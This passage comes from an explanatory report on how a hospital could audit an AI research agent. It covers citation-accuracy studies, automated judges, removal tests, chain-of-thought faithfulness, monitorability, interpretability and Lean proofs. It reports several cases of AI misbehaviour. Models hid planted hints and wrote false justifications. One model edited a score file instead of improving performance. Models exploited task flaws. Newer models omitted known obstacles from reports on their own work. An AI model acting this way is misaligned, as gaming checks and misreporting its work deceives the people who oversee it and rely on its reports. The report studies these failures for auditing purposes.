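Soundness is easy to miscalculate because Rasheed and colleagues explain the 0.25 score in their example in two ways. In a figure caption, they describe it as one valid citation out of four, which fits the formula. In the main text, they describe it as one claim out of four with a complete path, although the example has only three claims. The table above follows the formula.

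Coverage and soundness are most useful together. An agent that correctly cites a source for just one claim gets a soundness of 1, and only its low coverage shows that the rest of the report has no sources.

Contradiction transparency is the most useful addition, because a report can cite every paper accurately and still fail to disclose that their findings conflict. It is also the hardest to measure, since someone has to find all the conflicts before anyone can calculate the share disclosed. The formula covers only the sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent can avoid a bad score by failing to retrieve conflicting papers.

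The audit effort measure comes from Rasheed and colleagues, who define an auditable agent as one whose claims take far less effort to check than to produce. They suggest estimating this effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim. That estimate would rate a claim as easy to check if it rested on a single 300-page report. Their proposal includes no experiment, so the hospital has no typical values to compare with its 0.8 or its seven minutes.

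### What audits of research agents have found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems, with results as of 27 August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The five "deep research" modes, which search for longer and write longer reports, differed enormously:

| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
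|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

The exact values need caution. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. If almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of its accurate citations must have been attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The large gap between systems is probably real, but these products have changed since.

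Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. All 11 commercial models produced working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the sources supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. Some newer models did worse on this measure than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, down from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, down from 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

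They also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which a model with more passages to combine mixes up which fact came from which source. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. It may also leave more text between citations, which would lower its score because the scoring rule assigns uncited sentences to the next citation. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

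Chaganti's results partly fit the overload explanation. When he let the same small model read 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%. The agent still cited about 40% of the human researchers' papers, because the search step had missed most of the rest.

The hospital's vendor would want to know where in its system the errors arise. Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems in which searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator agent writes the final report. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

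To locate an error, Hirsch and colleagues compare a sentence with what its writer received:

1. A judge looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The judge discards passages that had no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. The judge compares the sentence's own citations with those of the passages. The agent may have dropped all of them or only some.

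If the sentence passes, the test moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and so on until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. In AI-Q, this traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, and about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The method is somewhat biased against the orchestrator because it starts there and stops at the first error, without counting earlier mistakes behind the same sentence.

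Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. Only 3.8% of AI-Q's extracted snippets were wrong, but its researcher agents, which combined documents, made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences. The researcher agents also ran on a weaker model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from combining documents. TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

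Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs on AI-Q. They either gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes, or told it not to use uncited information. On a larger set of 50 tasks, each repair raised citation recall by about five percentage points, from 64.5%, without reducing report quality. The standard errors are about four points, so the gain in recall could be partly due to chance.

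### How often the automated judges are wrong

Each of these audits uses a language model as the judge, so the model's errors affect the results. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 of their judge's decisions on support and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets. If the judge and the people had each marked half of the cases as supported, they would have agreed on 81% of them. Hirsch and colleagues' method gave the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences. With so few sentences, the true rate could reasonably be from 63% to 86%. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but do not report an error rate.

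Hirsch and colleagues' human annotators also disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.71 before a third person settled their differences. The method's kappa against the settled labels was 0.62, not far below that.

Judges do better on some tasks. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a judge and an expert on Chinese legal reports. The labels covered whether a cited law or case existed, whether the report described it accurately and whether it applied. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports a kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 for sorting citation failures into types.

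Models do much worse at checking disputed citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six models label citations and a person decide the 378 cases on which the models disagreed. On those cases, individual models agreed with the person about whether the source supported the claim only 43% to 67% of the time. The models also differed widely in strictness. GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of the citations it evaluated, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%. A vendor could therefore raise its score by about 20 points by choosing a lenient judge.

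Some of these disagreements come from unclear standards rather than misreading. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of 102 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. If a trial found that a programme "was associated with" fewer readmissions and a report says the programme "reduced" them, one careful reader may accept the claim and another may reject it.

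Errors that barely affect an average can make the judge unreliable for a single report. *LLMpedia* (2026) found that people and the judge disagreed most often about whether evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it. But the errors largely cancelled out in the totals. In one sample, the judge marked 33 claims as supported and people marked 37. That doesn't help the hospital's managers, who need to know which claims in their own report are wrong.

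A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a report has 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and the judge is wrong about one claim in five of either kind. It will correctly flag 8 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 18 supported ones. An analyst who checks all 26 will waste most of the time and still miss 2 bad claims. If the judge's error rates are known, the overall rate can be corrected:

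true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10

This recovers the 10% but does not identify the 10 claims.

Having several judges vote may not help much, because if most of them are too strict, the majority verdict will be too strict as well. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes this argument and recommends anchoring the results to a set of labels known to be correct. For the hospital, that would mean paying an expert to check a sample of claims before relying on the judge for the rest.

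### Cost and better models

Critics of provenance graphs object that they cost too much to maintain. Rasheed and colleagues reply that graph-based memory has made some agents cheaper and more successful, and that software can check a graph in milliseconds per claim. The first point is about agents using graphs to solve tasks, not about auditing their reports. The second is plausible for following arrows already in the graph, but someone or something must first decide whether each arrow should be labelled "supports".

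That decision is the expensive part of checking a citation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 such decisions and say paying people to make them would have cost too much. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about 10 minutes per sentence. At that rate, one person would need almost 24 hours to check a report of 142 statements, the average length for GPT-5's deep research mode in DeepTRACE. This is probably an overestimate, because the annotators' task was harder than an ordinary citation check. A graph that led straight to the right excerpt would save some of that time, but Rasheed and colleagues have not measured how much.

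The other objection is that better models will make graphs unnecessary. Rasheed and colleagues answer that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. Their answer is convincing at current error rates, because the managers have no other way to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. It would be less convincing if agents miscited only one source in a thousand, since occasional spot checks would then be enough for most purposes.

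They also argue that scale cannot fix citation errors, because a search by topic cannot represent contradiction. This goes too far, since the model that reads the passages can still notice when one contradicts the claim. Rasheed and colleagues' own soundness measure depends on this ability. More capable models seem to invent less, judging by the three systems Hirsch and colleagues compared. But citations got worse between successive Claude and GPT models in Onweller and colleagues' tests, which suggests that general progress doesn't automatically improve them.

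### Support and dependence

Even a perfect citation check would not establish that the agent used the sources it cites. A reader who knows nothing about the agent can check whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the claim depended on that source, which requires that changing the source would have changed the agent's output. For example, the hospital's agent might write a sentence from memory and then find a paper that fully supports it, even though the sentence did not depend on the paper.

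An agent may also read ten papers and cite only two, even though the other eight influence what it writes. If a journal later retracts one of those eight, readers can't tell from the citations that the report needs another look.

A direct test of dependence is to remove a document and run the model again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, do this with questions that require facts from more than one document. The model receives ten passages and answers with citations. It then answers again ten times, each time with a different passage missing. Each passage receives an influence score:

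influence = 0.8 × (change in answer) + 0.2 × (change in citations)

Each change is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the answer changes from "yes both American" to "yes both were American", the two versions share three of four distinct words, so the change in the answer is 0.25. If the citations stay the same, the influence score is 0.2. A change of wording therefore raises the score even when the meaning is identical.

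The score and the citation list together give one of four verdicts:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

The label "hallucinated citation" means only that removing the cited document made relatively little difference. The name is misleading, because the document exists and may fully support the answer.

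Faizan and Alharthi report the test's results for one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. The test classified one of them as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also classified seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

Much of this apparent mismatch between citations and influence comes from the threshold. The threshold is normally the median score for that question, so about half of the documents count as influential however large or small their effects are. Here the ten scores averaged 0.97 and none could exceed 1, so even the lowest must have been about 0.65 or higher. The supposedly hallucinated citation therefore had a large effect by the test's measure. Scores this high for nearly every document also suggest that the test was mostly detecting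 changes in wording.

The example doesn't show how common the problem is. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test, because it needs 11 runs per question instead of one. The model was also small, with 3 billion parameters.

A document may influence an answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Faizan and Alharthi point out that removing a document might only lower the probability of the winning word from 0.9 to 0.6. Their test can't detect this because their software did not give them access to the model's probabilities. Also, if two of the hospital's 14 papers report the same trial, removing either one may change nothing because the other remains. An auditor would have to remove both together to detect their influence, and 14 papers form 91 pairs. ContextCite, an earlier method that Faizan and Alharthi describe, removes random groups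 of passages and fits a simple model to the results. It needs access to the probabilities.

### Claims that come from training data

If the agent wrote a claim from memory, there is no document to remove. In principle, an auditor could delete a text from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the claim disappeared, but training a large model even once is far too expensive.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training text z and an output y, the usual estimate is

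influence of z on y = ∇ℓ(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which gives how small changes in each weight affect that loss. If z and y have similar gradients, training on z made y more likely. The matrix H describes how the weights interact. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has a billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes a small change to a fully trained model, which is only roughly true of language models.

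Even checking whether the estimates are right takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its results by retraining.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model slightly towards the text it generated, and separately away from it, and measure which training texts become more or less likely as a result. They report that their method scores better than earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still describe the general problem as open.

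OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that match the output word for word, and it returns results within seconds. An auditor can use it to confirm that a passage appears in the training data and to read it in context. But a match doesn't establish that the model learned the claim from that document, and the search misses documents that make the same claim in other words.

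A search by meaning can find such paraphrases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a search that compares the model's internal representation of an output with its representations of training texts. Influence functions were not feasible at that model's size, and the developers say that similarity is only a substitute for influence and does not show that a text caused the output.

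All of these methods require access to the training data, and most also require the model's weights. If the hospital's agent runs on a closed commercial model, only the provider can use these methods. The managers can still have someone look for a published source for each uncited claim and remove the claims that have none. This would establish whether the claims have support, though not where the model learned them.

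## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Before the hospital's agent wrote its report, it probably wrote a longer text that the managers never saw. Developers now train most leading models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The agent's chain of thought might include "The table mixes planned and unplanned returns, so I'll drop the planned ones and recompute." To an auditor, this looks like the derivation itself, because it seems to give the reasons behind what the agent did, whereas a citation gives a reason that a reader could accept.

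A model's written reasoning shows how it reached an answer only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Tests on many models have found that the reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer.

### Why the text exists

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why a model's written reasoning can be part of its computation. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers from first to last. After the last layer, the model writes a token and starts again at the first. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down and then reads it. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass must therefore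 go through the text.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to do so, because models also write out many steps they don't need. In the hospital's case, planning a 100-step analysis probably requires written steps, but deciding to call a borderline result "promising" may not, so the model could make that decision without writing down the reason. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, the text may contain only part of the relevant reasoning.

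Training doesn't push the written reasoning towards completeness either. It mainly rewards the final answer, so it favours steps that help the model reach a rewarded answer and gives no extra reward for recording accurately what caused that answer.

The managers may also be unable to get the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives reasons developers withhold it, including that competitors could train their own models on it.

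### The hint test

Nobody has a full account of what happens inside a large model, so a tester can't simply compare the text with the true reasoning. The hint test gets round this by adding one known influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a planted hint that points to a particular wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C.
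3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those, the rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 answers don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

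A switch to the hinted answer is good evidence that the hint influenced the model, but not proof. If a model changes its answer by chance to one of the other three options, it will pick the hinted one a third of the time. The test would then score the reasoning as unfaithful even though the hint had not influenced the answer. Testers can reduce this problem by turning off random sampling, though rounding differences can still change an answer.

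The best-known use of the test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor should not take length as a sign of candour.

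In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer instead. Both models are now well out of date, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

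Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The table leaves out one category, a reordering of the options, because it rarely changed an answer.

| Hint | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
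| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. Model size explained very little of the variation. Models most often mentioned the hints that resemble cheating. This is a problem for the hospital, because its agent is much more likely to come across an expert's opinion or last year's report than a stolen answer key.

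These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement and that the model may have changed between the two tests. He also scored the same texts with a second method, which looked for keywords and passed the unclear cases to three language models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. A vendor that quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore also say which hints and judge it used.

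Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, which is a strong claim given that nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer. But the gap is a good reason for the hospital to keep the reasoning text as well as the report.

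### What the hint test can miss

A model's written reasoning can leave out a hint without being false. Exame reports a criticism by Zaman and Srivastava, whose 2026 conference paper showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. An older approach, which Young attributes to Lanham and colleagues, tests more directly whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The tester cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake and checks whether the answer changes. When Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models, the effect varied greatly from task to task.

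The usual test hints also point to wrong answers, which may make them easier to notice. Young cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When a model uses a helpful hint without mentioning it, its answer is correct but its written derivation is misleading. If the hospital's agent had found 0.88 in an old slide deck and then written an analysis that arrived at 0.88, the managers would think they had two independent results when they had only one.

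Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks by comparing a model's arguments on logically contradictory questions. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether programme A costs more than programme B and when asked whether B costs more than A, at least one of its arguments is wrong. If it also changes its line of argument to fit each "yes", the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not fully faithful.

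### Influences that arrive through tools

In most hint tests, the hint is part of the question, but the hospital's agent gets most of its information by opening files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, to see whether it matters where the hint appears.

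Gema and colleagues gave each model a contested question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about which answer the user would prefer. The cue appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It gave the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails and browsing history. They counted only answers that took a side on questions where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

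Their standard is stricter than a mention of the hint. The reasoning has to record the decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculate how often a preference affects the answer without such a record:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

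All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the message and the tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed, for seven models, the gap in how often they adopted the preference without recording it. For Qwen 3.5, though, the gap narrowed mostly because the reasoning became less complete when the preference was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

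The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Two language models judged whether the reasoning in the same transcripts recorded a decision. Their agreement was substantial but imperfect, and one judge found a higher rate of recorded decisions than the other for every model tested. Each question also had only two sides, so some answers could have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record.

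Still, this is the closest test to the hospital's situation. Suppose the agent searched a shared folder and found an email in which the hospital's director wrote that the programme "has to survive the budget round". The agent's reasoning would be less likely to record the email's influence than if the director had written the same words in the request.

### Monitorability

Many safety researchers ask for monitorability, which is less demanding than faithfulness. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) defines it as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete for this. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and one such sentence is enough to alert a monitor.

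*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures monitorability by having a language model rate the chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). OpenAI's evaluations instead measure the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when a model misbehaves, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

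Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability was fragile and could decline with changes in training or model design. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that newer models had become harder to monitor (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, says the company takes the trend seriously and still regards monitorability as a core goal of its research. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

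The hospital can't easily look up how its own model compares. Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to disclose, including the model's scores on a range of faithfulness tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each disclosed some but not all of the five. Most of the published figures come from the developers' private evaluations, which outsiders can't readily repeat.

Good monitorability would not be enough to answer the managers' question. A monitor looks for signs of misconduct, and a single sign can justify stopping the agent. An auditor checking the 0.88 figure needs to know why the agent excluded 200 patients, and the written reasoning could reveal every act of sabotage without explaining the exclusion.

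### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model computes by examining its internal values instead of what it writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) uses attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "a number near 36".

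One of their graphs showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had two main paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That is a correct way to derive 95, but it doesn't describe the mechanism they found. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the case doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand would be equally inaccurate.

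In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, finds words that a model is disposed to write at some point, even if it never writes them. At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the current position and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

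J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying a state by this matrix and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts shows what the state generally makes the model more likely to say, whatever the current text is about.

The researchers could then change one of these words inside the model and see whether the answer changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This tests whether the answer depends on a step that the model never wrote down, which reading the output cannot show.

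In another case, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, before its release, to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. A similar reading beside the 0.88 would be a good reason to open the agent's files, but it would not prove misconduct, since the word might also appear if the model suspected that someone else had manipulated the data.

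Both techniques explain only part of a computation. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The patterns the Jacobian lens picks out never account for more than 10% of the variance in a model's internal activity, but this doesn't mean they account for only 10% of the reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues split the internal representations of concepts in two, the part visible to the lens held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part put the substituted concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other part.

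Deleting the patterns visible through the lens reduced multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The lens therefore seems to capture a part of the model's processing that matters greatly for deliberate reasoning, but to miss most of what the model does automatically. It also works mainly for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

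An auditor would get a list of suggestive words for each position in the text, which falls far short of explaining why the agent chose one regression over another. Producing the list requires access to the model's internal values, so a hospital using a closed model would depend on the provider for it.

### When the argument can stand on its own

There is a good argument that written reasoning doesn't need to show how the answer was reached. If the premises and steps of an argument are all on the page, a reader can check them regardless of how the writer arrived at them. Mathematicians accept a proof whether its author found it by hard work, by luck or in a dream. The school method confirms that 36 and 59 make 95, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't use it.

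Readers can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and software can do the checking if the proof is formal. The same is true of calculations that someone can repeat. If running the agent's script on the hospital's records gives 0.88, that result doesn't depend on why the agent wrote the script.

If a proof's premises are true, a reader can check its conclusion from the written argument alone, because new information can't invalidate a valid proof. But when an agent argues from evidence, such as 14 papers, a fifteenth paper could overturn even a reasonable conclusion, so the reader also needs to know how the agent chose the 14.

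Suppose there are 20 equally good trials of discharge programmes, ten of which found a benefit, and the agent cites only those ten. Each citation could pass every check, and the argument from those trials to a benefit would be reasonable. A faithful record would show that the agent had dropped the other ten. Without one, an auditor could still discover the problem by repeating the search, but that would mean redoing much of the work the managers had delegated to the agent.

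Judgement calls are harder to repair. The agent may have to decide whether the patients in a trial are similar enough to the hospital's own. Its verdict is useful only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. The strength of the evidence is

P(agent says "similar" | they are similar) / P(agent says "similar" | they are not)

For a careful agent, these probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.3. The ratio is 3, so the verdict triples the odds that the patients really are similar. If the agent says "similar" whenever the director wants the programme to survive, both probabilities are 1 and the verdict leaves the odds unchanged. The written justification could be identical in both cases. The agent's reasons would stop mattering if the managers ignored the verdict and compared the patients themselves, but then they would not be using its judgement either. The same problem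 arises when an agent chooses between defensible analyses.

Some reasons are never written down. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models had to follow a source but departed from it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. These are older models, and the sources were chosen so that the models would resist them, so the rates don't carry over to a hospital report. But even Claude's texts, which gave a reason, would look responsible to a reader who didn't know the model had been told to follow the source.

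OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If the hospital's agent had tried to get data on readmissions to other hospitals, failed, and left this out of its report, a reader could check every sentence without learning of the failure, but the log of tool calls would contain the attempt.

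The hospital can also use a removal test like Faizan and Alharthi's, which doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning, but only for influences someone already suspects, such as the director's email. It could add runs in which the email is changed so that the director wants to close the programme. If the conclusions differ from the original ones by more than they do between identical runs, the email affected them, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

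## Checking the steps by formal proof and by recomputation

Formal proof and recomputation let an auditor check a derivation without relying on the agent's account of its reasons. These checks are much stricter than a careful reading, but they apply only to what the formal statement or the code expresses.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a precise language. A definition gives the meaning of a term, such as "prime number". A statement is a claim about the defined terms, and a proof derives it in steps, each of which must follow from what came before by one of a few fixed rules.

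To produce these steps, a mathematician or an AI system writes commands such as "simplify this expression", and Lean's automation expands them into a detailed proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step. If any step is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust the automation or the person or AI system that wrote the commands.

The reader has to trust the kernel, but this risk is fairly small because the kernel is short and programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs. The reader also has to accept the axioms, the statements that a proof takes for granted. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but an author can add more. For example, an author who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then derive it in one line. Authors can also leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved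 step with a warning. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, including such gaps, so an auditor can detect both problems in seconds.

It is much harder to tell whether the formal statement means what the informal one says. Suppose someone wants to prove that discharge programmes never increase readmissions, which is false, and writes this in Lean:

```
def reduction (before after : Nat) : Nat := before - after

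theorem programme_never_harms (before after : Nat) :
    0 ≤ reduction before after := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the theorem. The word "Nat" restricts the numbers to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Lean's subtraction on these numbers stops at 0. A hospital whose readmissions rose from 50 to 60 gets a reduction of 0 instead of −10. The theorem therefore establishes only that a number that cannot be negative is at least 0. The proof is valid, and the kernel does not check whether the theorem's name matches its statement. Replacing "Nat" with "Int", which allows negative numbers, would make the statement false, and no proof would pass.

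Researchers have measured how often AI translations into formal statements are faithful. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that an early model translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle, another proof assistant. In *FormalMATH*, Yu and colleagues (2025) first filtered machine translations with software, including language models that compared each translation with the original. Human experts then kept about 72% of the statements that had passed. Today's models are much stronger, so neither figure is a good estimate of their error rate, but the second result is a reason not to rely on automatic filters alone. The Lean project's own leaderboard for AI systems accordingly uses software to verify submitted solutions but has new problem statements carefully reviewed.

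### The 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far of machine-written mathematics began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They concern 372 problems in fields such as geometry, algebra and computer science, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release came with weaker assurances than the ten results OpenAI had published in August. Those all had Lean proofs, and OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it took responsibility for their correctness.

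About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI mathematics manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each manuscript has one main result, about 300 have a Lean proof, which matches the number in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and acknowledges that some results without a Lean proof could be wrong.

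Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. Infobae credits experts with finding the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them.

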